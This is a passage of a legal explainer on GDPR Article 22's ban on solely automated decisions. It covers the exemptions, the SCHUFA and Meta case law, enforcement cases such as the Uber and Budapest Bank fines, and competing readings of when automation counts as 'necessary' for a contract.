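# How exemptions weaken rules on automated decisions, and what that means for AI safety law

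## What does Article 22 forbid, and what does it allow?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It has applied to companies and public authorities since 25 May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made by software alone, such as when a bank's system turns down a loan, a recruiter's system rejects a job application, or a ride-hailing platform's system closes a driver's account, and nobody at the company looks at the case. The article forbids such decisions when they seriously affect a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

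Firms that automate decisions about their customers usually have a contract with them, or are about to sign one, and nearly any firm can put a consent box on a web page. If a company can meet the conditions of the contract and consent exemptions by drafting its own paperwork, the ban forbids little. Legislators who write safety duties for AI companies face the same problem wherever a contract or a ticked consent box can lift the duty.

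### The elements of the rule

Article 22(1) gives a person the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects for that person or affects them "similarly significantly". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation binds national courts, set out three conditions for the rule to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The right belongs to the "data subject", the GDPR's term for the person whom the data describe, so it protects human beings and not companies.

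Suppose Marta applies on a bank's website for a €5,000 loan to replace her car. Software collects her income, repayment record and credit score, compares the total with a threshold, and shows her a refusal within seconds.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the Court of Justice read the word broadly and relied on recital 71. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but are not binding. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers, along with online recruitment without human intervention.

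The refusal is also solely automated, because nobody at the bank saw the application. If a loan officer had clicked "confirm", whether the refusal was solely automated would depend on how much thought the officer gave the decision.

Article 22 covers decisions that "similarly significantly" affect a person as well as those with legal effects. This matters for Marta because she never had a right to the loan, so the refusal arguably leaves her legal position unchanged. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice held on that basis that the score itself affected the applicant at least significantly. Marta is also applying as an individual, whereas Article 22 would generally not cover an application from a limited company.

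### The exemptions and what they cost

With every element present, the refusal is unlawful unless one of the exemptions in Article 22(2) covers it.

The bank would probably rely first on the contract exemption in Article 22(2)(a), which covers a decision "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person. It would argue that it cannot lend online at any scale without automatic screening. Whether the automated refusal was necessary or merely cheaper depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". The bank could instead use the consent exemption in Article 22(2)(c) by asking Marta, before she applies, to agree explicitly to a decision by software.

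Article 22(2)(b) exempts decisions that EU or national law authorises, and Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as examples. Only a legislator, not the bank, can create this exemption. Germany has a statute on credit scoring, but the administrative court in Wiesbaden that heard the SCHUFA case seriously doubted that it qualified, because it regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court but set limits for any such statute. The statute must contain its own safeguards, respect the GDPR's general principles, and not fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's rights.

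Marta keeps some protection under every exemption. If the bank relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it, at a minimum, to let her ask for a person at the bank to step in, give her side and contest the refusal. Recital 71 adds an explanation of the decision, which the binding text of Article 22(3) omits, and states that such decisions should not concern a child. Separate articles require the bank to tell her that it decides automatically, and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

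Article 22(4) is stricter where the decision rests on sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These are data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data that identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. If the bank's software reads Marta's account statements and gives weight to monthly payments to a clinic, contractual necessity is no longer enough. The bank needs either her explicit consent to the use of the health data or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case it needs suitable safeguards.

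Article 9, which governs sensitive data generally, allows the EU or a member state to provide that a person's consent cannot lift the prohibition on processing that data. The drafters included no matching clause in Article 22(2)(c), the consent exemption for automated decisions.

### Falling outside the rule altogether

An exemption lifts the ban if certain conditions are met. A scope limit is a definition or threshold that keeps a case outside the rule from the start, so those conditions never apply. If Marta's refusal lacks any element in Article 22(1), the bank does not have to show under Article 22 that the decision was necessary or that she consented. She has no right to a human reviewer under Article 22(3), and Article 22(4) does not apply. The bank may also have no special duty to inform her about the logic behind the decision. The rest of the GDPR still binds the bank, including the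 need for a lawful ground and the general rules on sensitive data.

It is therefore better for the bank to fall outside Article 22 than to be covered by it with a good exemption, so companies will probably put their effort into staying outside it.

That was the issue in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a private company, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and others. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

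If that had been right, the score would have been only a preparatory step, and Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. The lender would have taken the decision, but lenders generally do not know how the agency arrived at a score, so the lender could not have explained it, and each company could have blamed the other. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, noted shortly after the judgment that lenders often look at more than the score but automatically refuse anyone below a certain threshold, which makes it hard to say where the decision happens.

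The Court of Justice saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22, so it ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency that calculates the score therefore needs its own exemption.

This narrowed the scope limit without removing it. The law firm TLT, in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, noted that an agency remains outside the article if its clients give the score no significant weight, and expected agencies to ask lenders for assurances of this. A lender can give that assurance in one sentence of a contract. A false assurance should not help, because the test depends on what lenders actually do. But a regulator would have to go through the lender's records to find out whether it was false, and Marta would have no way of knowing.

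### Where the rule came from

The idea dates back at least to France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their only basis.

The EU took up the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. According to Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler's *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022), the provision was included at France's insistence and modelled on earlier French law. Article 15 gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects that was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their work performance, creditworthiness or reliability.

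The 1995 Directive let a company automate a decision in the course of a contract if the decision gave the person what they had asked for, or if suitable safeguards were in place. A lender could have approved Marta's loan automatically without safeguards, but would have needed them to refuse it automatically. The GDPR tightened this exemption by requiring the automated decision to be necessary for the contract. It also added an exemption for consent, which, as Thouvenin and colleagues note, the Directive did not have.

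Article 15 has a reputation for having had little practical effect. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) write in *The European Union general data protection regulation* that the Directive as a whole was also poorly enforced and that few companies complied, which they blame on low fines. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could then impose.

### A ban, or a right that someone has to use?

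Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, but does not explicitly forbid controllers from making them. This wording, inherited from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, caused a long argument about whether a bank in a case like Marta's breaks the law by refusing an applicant automatically, or only by ignoring her if she objects.

A directive leaves each member state to write the rule into its own law, and after 1995 they did so differently. According to Thouvenin and colleagues, Austria, Belgium, Finland and Germany enacted a ban, the United Kingdom a right to object, and Italy a mixture of the two. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so the rule had to be the same everywhere, but the text did not make it obvious whether that rule was a ban or a right to object.

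Enforcement depends heavily on whether Article 22(1) is a ban or a right. If it is a ban, the bank is in breach as soon as its software refuses an applicant, unless an exemption applies. A regulator can fine it even if nobody complained, and even if a human would also have refused the loan. If it is a right, the bank may automate every decision, provided it can hand the case to a human when an applicant asks and no exemption applies. Probably few applicants know that Article 22 exists, so on this reading nearly all automatic refusals would go unchallenged.

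The plain wording of Article 22 supported those who read it as a right rather than a prohibition, as did its place in a chapter headed "Rights of the data subject". They also pointed out that the GDPR requires controllers to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1)", and argued that it would be odd for a law to require notice of something it prohibits.

Most scholars nevertheless read the article as a ban, and so did the regulators' joint working party in its 2018 guidelines. Their best argument was the consent exemption. If Marta only had a right to object, she could accept an automated decision by not objecting, and the exemption would be unnecessary. They also cited the EU's companion directive on police data, adopted on the same day as the GDPR, which explicitly prohibits such decisions. That argument seems weaker, since the directive equally shows that the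 legislators could write an explicit ban when they wanted one.

Thouvenin and colleagues conceded that the consent exemption was a powerful argument against their view, but still concluded that Article 22 creates a right rather than a prohibition. They based this on the provision's purpose and on what was then the draft EU AI Act. They also blamed the legislators for leaving such a basic question open.

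In 2023 the Court of Justice sided with the majority, holding that Article 22(1) is a "prohibition in principle" that a person does not need to invoke individually. The Court gave the point a single paragraph and did not address the argument about notice, but the holding is clear and binding. The Irish regulator still uses the older phrasing in its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which opens by telling readers that they have a right and states a few lines later that such processing is "permitted only" under the exemptions.

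### Who enforces it

Each member state has at least one data protection authority, an independent regulator that can investigate, order changes and impose fines. Germany has a national one and one for each federal state. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, issues guidelines and settles disputes between them.

A breach of Article 22 falls in the GDPR's higher band of fines, which goes up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €2 billion. Hoofnagle and colleagues expected regulators to keep the very large fines for serious wrongdoing.

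People can also complain to an authority, appeal against its decision, or take the company directly to court. None of this is quick. OQ complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, and it rejected her complaint in June 2020. The Court of Justice ruled on the Wiesbaden court's questions in December 2023, and the case then had to go back to Wiesbaden.

### The pending amendment

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from the general ban, as does the digital rights network EDRi (2026).

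The member states' governments, which legislate jointly with the European Parliament, were more cautious. Their compromise draft of April 2026, explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions but loosens the contract exemption through a recital. Under the recital, a decision can be necessary even if it could also be taken without software. The Commission's proposal contains a similar change. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute, whose researchers concluded that it would have strengthened Uber's position against drivers whose accounts it had closed after its systems flagged suspected fraud.

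The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to agree its own in February. Negotiations between the two can start only after that, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until those negotiations produce a new law, the ban and its exemptions stand as the legislators wrote them in 2016.

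## How often has Article 22 been enforced?

There does not seem to be an official count of decisions under Article 22. The closest substitute is *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a study launched in May 2022 by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The study draws on more than 70 documents from 18 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. Only 19 of the documents were court rulings. The rest were enforcement decisions, opinions on particular cases and general guidance, so they cover fewer than 70 actual disputes.

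The researchers used publicly available judgments, decisions and guidelines, and added facts from press releases, regulators' annual reports and news stories. They included some cases from before the GDPR applied. This is a sensible way to learn how courts and regulators read the law, but the cases are not a representative sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how often regulators act when a company breaks the rule.

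It is harder to establish how many of the cases depended on Article 22. *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna) presents its findings element by element, without totals. It reports only that the threshold for falling under the article is high, and that courts and regulators have "often" found cases that reach it.

A later Future of Privacy Forum post, *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, gives a rough idea, because it cites cases by their numbers in the study. The numbers run to at least 39, and the post cites 28 of them. It links eight to a specific element of Article 22. Six of those are about whether the article applied at all: three Amsterdam rulings on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, a Portuguese decision on software that monitors students during exams, an Austrian case on software that assessed jobseekers, and a Dutch case on applicants for gun licences.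 The other two are Italian fines on the food delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho, which had not put proper safeguards in place. The post mentions the contract exemption once, as a possible justification for recruitment software.

Eight is a minimum, since the cases were chosen for a paper about the draft AI Act. But many of the remaining cases clearly have little to do with Article 22. Four, for example, are actions against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had no lawful ground for using people's biometric data.

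### From 2022 to 2026

The law firm CMS runs Enforcement Tracker, a public database of GDPR fines. Its entry on one Hungarian fine, *Budapest Bank Zrt*, ranks that fine 216th out of 3,051. Each entry lists the articles the regulator cited, so a reader could find every fine that cites Article 22.

Counting fines would be a poor way to measure how the article works. The count would leave out court rulings, orders that came without a fine, and decisions in which a regulator considered Article 22 and concluded that it did not apply. It would also leave out every case in which a company lawfully relied on an exemption, and those cases matter most for judging whether the exemptions have left the rule with little effect.

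Later reviews add less than one might expect. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) analyses the SCHUFA judgment alongside national decisions, but the Forum's study had covered several of those decisions (Uber, Ola, Deliveroo, Foodinho) four years earlier. The main additions are two Court of Justice judgments, SCHUFA itself and a February 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. In the second, the Court held that trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain a score.

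The biggest change came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 and Article 13's duty to inform people as the legal basis. The fine is the second-largest ever imposed under the GDPR, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). It is more than 300 times the €2.6 million that Foodinho was fined in 2021. This one case probably now accounts for nearly all Article 22 fines by value.

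The fine against Uber took a long time. A French human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, as CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains, and the fine covers conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber disputes part of the findings and maintains that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, whose headline gives the sum in dollars.

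### What the decisions turned on

Sorting these decisions by the ground on which they were decided takes some judgement. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna treat the Austrian jobseeker case and the Dutch gun licence case as automation that fell outside Article 22 and needed only an ordinary lawful ground. The Forum's later post uses the same two cases to argue that a decision can fall under Article 22 even when a human has the final say. The table below leaves both cases out.

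Some courts have ruled on automated systems without deciding whether Article 22 applied. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI, a system that the Dutch government used to detect benefit fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) quotes the judges' statement that whether the GDPR's definition of an automated decision applied was irrelevant to their review under the Convention.

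Regulators often rely on the GDPR's duties to inform and explain. *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, comments on a fine imposed on that basis in financial services.

| Ground | Decision | What it turned on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | SCHUFA, Court of Justice, 2023 | A credit score can itself be an automated decision | Mike |
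| Scope | Uber and Ola, Amsterdam District Court | How seriously the software affected drivers | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Scope | Exam monitoring, Portuguese regulator | Whether staff had guidance on when to follow the software | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Scope | Uber, Dutch regulator, 2026 | Automated decisions about drivers; also a failure to inform them | European Data Protection Board |
| Contract exemption | None named | Recruitment appears only as an open question | Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna |
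| Consent exemption | Mevaluate, Italian Court of Cassation | Consent is valid only if people have adequate information | Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna |
| Authorisation by law | Slovak Constitutional Court | The law must add protections when state agencies automate assessments | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Safeguards | Foodinho, Italian regulator, 2021 | The company used the contract exemption without the required safeguards | Lazcoz and de Hert |
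| Safeguards | Deliveroo, Italian regulator | The company did not check that its decisions about riders were accurate | Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna |
| Another GDPR rule | Budapest Bank, Hungarian regulator, 2022 | No lawful ground, too little information, no way to object | Enforcement Tracker |
| Another GDPR rule | Klarna, Swedish regulator, 2022 | The privacy notice did not explain what leads to a refusal | Mike |
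| Another GDPR rule | Financial company, Hamburg regulator, 2025 | Explaining automated decisions to customers | Clyde & Co |
| Another law | SyRI, District Court of The Hague, 2020 | The right to private life | Lazcoz and de Hert |

The table is a selection, so the proportions in it mean little. Still, the row for the contract exemption is odd, because this is probably the easiest exemption for a company with customers to claim. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna named no decision that depended on whether automation was necessary for a contract. Foodinho relied on the exemption, but the regulator faulted its safeguards.

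The published decisions would look much the same whether Article 22 is weakened by its scope limits or by the contract exemption. Companies may mostly argue that the article does not apply to them, in which case they never need an exemption. They may instead routinely rely on the contract exemption without being challenged, which would leave the rule with little effect.

### The Hungarian bank case

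Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. The software also ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees then chose which of them customer service should phone to find out what was wrong.

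The Hungarian data protection authority noticed the system while handling another matter and opened an investigation in 2021. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the bank told customers nothing about this analysis and gave them no technical means to object to it, and it knew this when it planned the system.

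The bank relied on its "legitimate interests", a general lawful ground under the GDPR that allows a company to process data without consent if its interests outweigh those of the people affected. The company must weigh those interests properly and document how it did so. According to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025), the bank wanted to retain customers and run its operations more efficiently, but neither its privacy notice nor its balancing test separated the processing for each purpose. The bank also carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written risk assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. It rated the system as high risk, but did not examine whether the system's analysis was proportionate and offered no real remedy.

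The regulator criticised how poorly the tool predicted emotions, but did not object to the use of AI as such. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR* (2022) reports the regulator's view that companies may use AI to assess people's emotions only in rare situations where the benefits outweigh the possible harm, such as the treatment of certain patients.

On 8 February 2022 the regulator ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, allowed the rest of the processing to continue only if the bank made it lawful, and fined it 250 million forints (published conversions range from €634,000 to €665,000). The fine was the largest for data protection in Hungary's history and made up almost two-thirds of the total the regulator imposed that year.

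The decision cites eleven provisions of the GDPR on lawfulness, purpose, information, objection and system design, but not Article 22, and the regulator's summary gives no reason. Article 22 probably did not apply, because employees chose whom to call and a phone call is hard to describe as a legal or similarly significant effect on the customer. Article 22 limits decisions, but the regulator went further and stopped the emotion analysis itself, whether or not a decision followed.

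### Dead letter, or one rule among many?

Predictions that Article 22 would be as ineffective as its predecessor, Article 15 of the 1995 Directive, are about as old as the GDPR. Lazcoz and de Hert cite earlier scholars who described Article 15 as rarely enforced and easy to get around, and compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because its holes were so large. Regulating for Globalization's *The new normal data protection in the era of automation* (2020) argued that Article 22 was narrow, vague and full of loopholes that controllers could abuse. Lazcoz and de Hert concluded in 2022 that it had become "an unenforceable second-class right". They pointed out that neither article had been central to a case before the Court of Justice, and that national precedents were scarce.

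That description was fair at the time, but part of it is out of date. The Court of Justice has since decided SCHUFA, and the Uber fine, if it stands, proves that a regulator can enforce the article at great cost to a company. "Unenforceable" is therefore no longer accurate, but "rarely enforced" still seems right, based on the cases that happened to become public.

The Forum's researchers drew a more positive conclusion from much of the same material. They found that the GDPR as a whole had protected people effectively, even where the automation did not meet Article 22's high threshold. Regulators had required companies to disclose the factors behind a decision, used the principle of fairness against discrimination, and set strict conditions for consent. The Budapest Bank case fits this reading well.

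It has a weak point, which the Forum concedes in its own post. If the refusal of Marta's car loan falls outside Article 22, the other rules do not give her the right to a human reviewer or the right to contest the outcome. Much also depends on which other rule the regulator enforces. A company that breaches the transparency rules can often comply by writing a better privacy notice, without changing how it makes decisions. The rest of the GDPR can therefore replace Article 22 more easily as a basis for fines than as a protection for someone like Marta.

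Mike is more optimistic about Article 22 itself, and sees its combination of a ban with exemptions and conditions as a strength. On this view, the exemptions let companies run automated systems lawfully, while the conditions force them to explain those systems and give human reviewers real authority. That works only if companies meet the conditions, and Mike's evidence comes from decided cases, where someone checked whether they had.

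Lazcoz and de Hert would rely less on individuals and more on the GDPR's principle of accountability. They want companies to plan human oversight in their impact assessments and keep evidence that it works. They admit that these assessments have limits. Budapest Bank's assessment identified a high risk, but the bank used the system anyway until the regulator came across it.

### What the published cases leave out

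Many decisions never become public. According to CMS, the Hungarian regulator can publish a decision with the company's name if it affects many people, concerns a public body or involves a serious breach. It can choose to publish other decisions without names. It opened 2,285 formal proceedings of all kinds between 2021 and 2023, but Enforcement Tracker lists only 75 Hungarian fines since the GDPR began to apply. Most of those proceedings presumably ended without a fine, and an outsider cannot tell how many involved automated decisions.

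Settled complaints leave even less of a record. If Marta complains, and the bank has someone review her application again and grants the loan, the authority may close the file. No published figures seem to exist on how many settled complaints concerned automated decisions.

Other people never find out that they had anything to complain about. If Marta's bank believes that a loan officer's click takes her refusal outside Article 22, it will probably not mention the software. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, regulators and courts mostly agree that the special duty to explain an automated decision covers only decisions within the article. Marta cannot easily check the bank's view because, as Lazcoz and de Hert note, the GDPR gives people no right to information about the human who supposedly took part. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen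 Borgesius, 2018) describes the same difficulty with discrimination, because people often cannot tell why a system decided as it did and so cannot judge whether it treated them unfairly.

Budapest Bank's customers were in that position. They could not have complained about the analysis because nobody had told them about it. Uber's drivers at least knew they had lost access to their accounts, and they had an association to bring a complaint for them.

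Case databases also leave out companies that obeyed Article 22, such as a lender that kept human underwriters or dropped a plan to automate because of it. A low number of cases could mean that few companies break the law or that few get caught.

Even the cases that appear in databases may not be final. CMS writes that companies have appealed against the highest Hungarian fines "quite successfully", so a database entry does not prove that the company paid. The cases are also old by the time they appear. The Uber fine of 2026 concerns the company's conduct up to 2022 and does not cover the systems that companies have introduced since.

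Authorities have limited resources to look for more cases. Hungary's authority has 135 staff and a budget of about €5.4 million for 2025, and it also has to enforce the country's freedom of information law. But a survey costs less than an investigation. For 2025 the European Data Protection Board coordinated an action on the right to have data erased, and the Hungarian authority planned to take part by sending a joint questionnaire, mainly to banks. Authorities could use a similar questionnaire to ask banks how many decisions they make without human involvement, which exemption they rely on, and how many customers have asked for a human reviewer.

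## When is an automated decision necessary for a contract?

The contract exemption depends on the word "necessary", which the GDPR does not define. Courts and regulators have rarely had to interpret it in Article 22 cases, so lawyers have used several meanings. The refusal of Marta's car loan is lawful under only some of them.

### The decision, or its automation

The current exemption lifts the ban "if the decision" is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, as Noguera quotes it in a commentary on the SCHUFA judgment. "The decision" could mean the bank's choice whether to lend to Marta. The bank must make that choice before it can sign a loan agreement, and EU consumer credit law requires it to check whether she can repay. On this reading, the exemption would cover almost every decision to accept or reject a customer. "Necessary" would exclude only decisions that have little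 to do with the contract, such as cancelling Marta's credit card because her loan application went badly.

"The decision" could also mean the kind of decision that Article 22(1) describes, one made by software alone. The bank would then have to show that it needed to decide without human involvement, which is much harder.

The text supports the stricter reading, because the phrase refers back to Article 22(1). The legislators also added the word "necessary", which was not in the 1995 Directive, and the addition would have changed very little if any decision about a contract still qualified.

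The easier version is still common in practice. The trade publisher GRC World Forums illustrates the exemption with a loan contract between a person and their bank, based on a third-party credit score, a case much like Marta's.

The exemption's wording may also help credit agencies, because it refers to a contract with "a" data controller, which need not be the controller that takes the decision. SCHUFA has no contract with loan applicants, but it could argue that Marta's contract with her bank covers the score. The score would still have to be necessary for that contract, and the bank could often learn as much from her payslips.

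### If a human could have decided

In EU law, a measure usually counts as necessary only if no milder one would achieve the same aim equally well. Under a strict reading of the contract exemption, having a person decide is a milder alternative. Loan officers decided on car loans long before software did, so on this reading Marta's bank did not need to automate her refusal, and it broke the law unless she had explicitly consented.

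The bank could reply that a loan officer is less effective, because the officer needs two days and the software needs seconds. That depends on how the aim is described. Two days hardly matter if the aim is to lend Marta €5,000 for a car, but the officer can't meet the aim if it is an instant loan. A company that can choose the description when it designs the product can easily get around the strict reading.

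It is also debatable whether a decision by a human is less intrusive. A loan officer who reads Marta's account statements learns about her payments to the clinic, and may live in her street. Many applicants would prefer software for that reason. But Article 22 protects the chance that somebody considers a person's circumstances before a serious decision, not secrecy, and a program that compares a total with a threshold does not consider those circumstances.

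A bigger problem with the strict reading is that people can make nearly any decision, given enough staff and time. The contract exemption would then cover little beyond decisions that must be made faster than a person can act, such as blocking a suspected fraudulent card payment within a second. That is a reason to doubt the strict reading, because legislators rarely write an exemption that they expect hardly anyone to use.

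The right to a human reviewer in Article 22(3) supports this objection. The legislators must have expected companies that rely on the exemption to employ people who can take the decision. If employing such people were enough to make automation unnecessary, the exemption and its safeguard could hardly ever apply together.

This argument works against the most extreme version of the strict reading, but not against a moderate one. A bank may have enough officers to review the few refusals that applicants contest, but too few to review all its applications. It could still let the software approve loans alone and have an officer read every application the software would refuse. Marta's neighbour, who has a good score, would get his money in seconds, while Marta would wait until the next day for a decision from a bank where a person had read her application. The 1995 Directive drew a similar line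 between approvals and refusals. On the moderate version, the exemption does not cover Marta's refusal if the bank could work this way and chooses not to.

### If the contract would fail without it

The Court of Justice has interpreted nearly the same words in Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR, which allows a company to process personal data without consent if the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), a dispute between Facebook's owner and the German competition authority, the Court had to decide whether this provision covered Meta's practice of combining data about its users from different sources.

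Under the Court's test, the processing must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose that is integral to what the company owes the person under the contract. The company must be able to show why it could not achieve the main subject matter of the contract without the processing, and there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. Processing does not meet the test just because it is useful or the contract mentions it.

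Marta's bank would probably fail this test too. The main subject matter of her contract is a loan, and banks can grant loans without automated refusals. The word "objectively" also makes it harder for the bank to rely on its own description of the product.

The indispensability test differs from the strict reading when speed is part of what the customer wants. Suppose a shopper at an online checkout asks to pay €80 in 30 days. The arrangement is useful only if the lender answers before the shopper leaves the page, and no lender could have a person review every purchase made at midnight, so an automated answer is arguably indispensable to that contract. Under the strict reading, one could still object that the shopper can pay by card today and have a person consider the credit application tomorrow.

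The Court has not held that the test from the Meta case applies to Article 22, but there are good reasons to think it would. Both provisions are in the same regulation and use the phrase "necessary for" a contract, and courts generally read exceptions to data protection rules narrowly. It would also be strange if a company needed a better justification to store Marta's address than to have a machine refuse her a loan.

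However, the two provisions deal with different things. Under Article 6(1)(b), the bank has to justify using Marta's income data, which it needs whether software or a loan officer decides. It can easily do that without explaining why nobody looked at her case. A court that borrowed the test would have to apply it to the automation itself, which would raise the objection from Article 22(3) again. The court would have some room to answer that objection, because the test requires alternatives to be "workable".

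### If there are too many applications

The regulators' joint working party took a more practical line in its 2018 guidelines, which the European Data Protection Board later endorsed. It accepted that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical. Its example was a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one position and may need software to discard unsuitable ones before it can draw up a shortlist.

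The guidelines allow less automation than the example suggests, because the working party also wrote that automation is not necessary if another effective and less intrusive method exists. A large number of applications therefore makes automation necessary only if it rules out such methods.

If a high volume of applications can make automated decisions necessary, Marta's rights depend on how many applications her lender receives. An online lender that receives 20,000 a day could try to argue that its staff cannot review them all, but a local bank that receives 40 could not plausibly do so.

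As a made-up but realistic example, suppose the online lender would refuse half of its 20,000 daily applicants, and a loan officer needs 15 minutes to review each refusal. The reviews would take 2,500 hours a day, the work of just over 300 full-time officers. At €40 an hour, they would cost €100,000 a day, or €10 for each loan the lender grants. A €5,000 loan over three years at 8% earns about €640 in interest. The lender could therefore afford the officers, though it would have to hire and train several hundred people, and its customers would wait longer. Whether that makes human review "impractical" or only unwelcome is a matter of judgement, and the guidelines do not settle it.

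The lender also influences how many applications it receives. If it closes its branches, dismisses its loan officers and advertises 60-second loans, it creates the volume that it then cites as its reason for automating. An employer with one attractive vacancy has much less control over how many people apply.

| Decision | Strict reading | Indispensability test | Volume reading |
|---|---|---|---|
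| Blocking a card payment within a second as suspected fraud | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| Refusing €80 of credit at an online checkout | Probably not necessary | Probably necessary | Probably necessary |
| Refusing Marta's loan, at a lender with 20,000 applications a day | Not necessary | Probably not necessary | Arguably necessary |
| Refusing Marta's loan, at a bank with 40 applications a day | Not necessary | Probably not necessary | Not necessary |

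### What regulators have accepted

The clearest statement on the exemption comes from a 2019 Finnish decision about Svea Ekonomi, a lender that decided online credit applications automatically. According to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, the Finnish data protection authority found that the automatic process did not consider the applicant's financial position. The authority objected that age alone does not show whether an applicant can or will repay, and it ordered the company to change how it assesses creditworthiness.

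The Ombudsman also classified the service as automated decision-making under Article 22 "in which the decision is essential" for concluding or performing the credit agreement. This is the language of the contract exemption, and it follows the easier version of the necessity test, in which a lender has to take some decision before it lends. It does not seem to have mattered whether a person could have taken that decision.

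The result is odd because the Ombudsman had just found that the software ignored the applicant's finances. Even if a credit agreement requires a credit decision, it is hard to see why it required this one. Under the indispensability test, the company would have had to justify its software's decision, including the role of age.

Svea had faced a separate case under Finnish discrimination law over a refused loan. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that the company first told the applicant it did not have to justify its decision. It then said it had relied on a rating from a scoring service, which combined data from various databases and did not consider the creditworthiness of individual applicants. The company conceded that this might seem unfair. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year. A lender that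 gives this explanation would struggle to argue that the refusal was necessary for a contract with that particular applicant.

Other authorities have also left the automation in place and objected to something else, as in the Foodinho, Klarna and Hamburg cases. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The questions before the Court of Justice were about her right to an explanation, so it did not decide whether the refusal had needed to be automated.

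These cases are weak evidence that regulators accept the exemption, because an authority that can prove a privacy notice was bad has no reason to also argue about necessity and risk losing on appeal. But the effect on companies is much the same as if regulators did accept it. A lender that wants to know whether it may automate refusals will find a Finnish decision that assumed lenders may, and several fines issued without addressing the question.

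The Dutch fine against Uber is the obvious exception. The regulator could not have found a breach of Article 22 if a valid exemption had covered Uber's decisions. But Uber mainly argues that it did not automate permanent deactivations, so a court may decide an appeal on whether Article 22 applies, without considering the contract exemption.

### The Digital Omnibus, draft by draft
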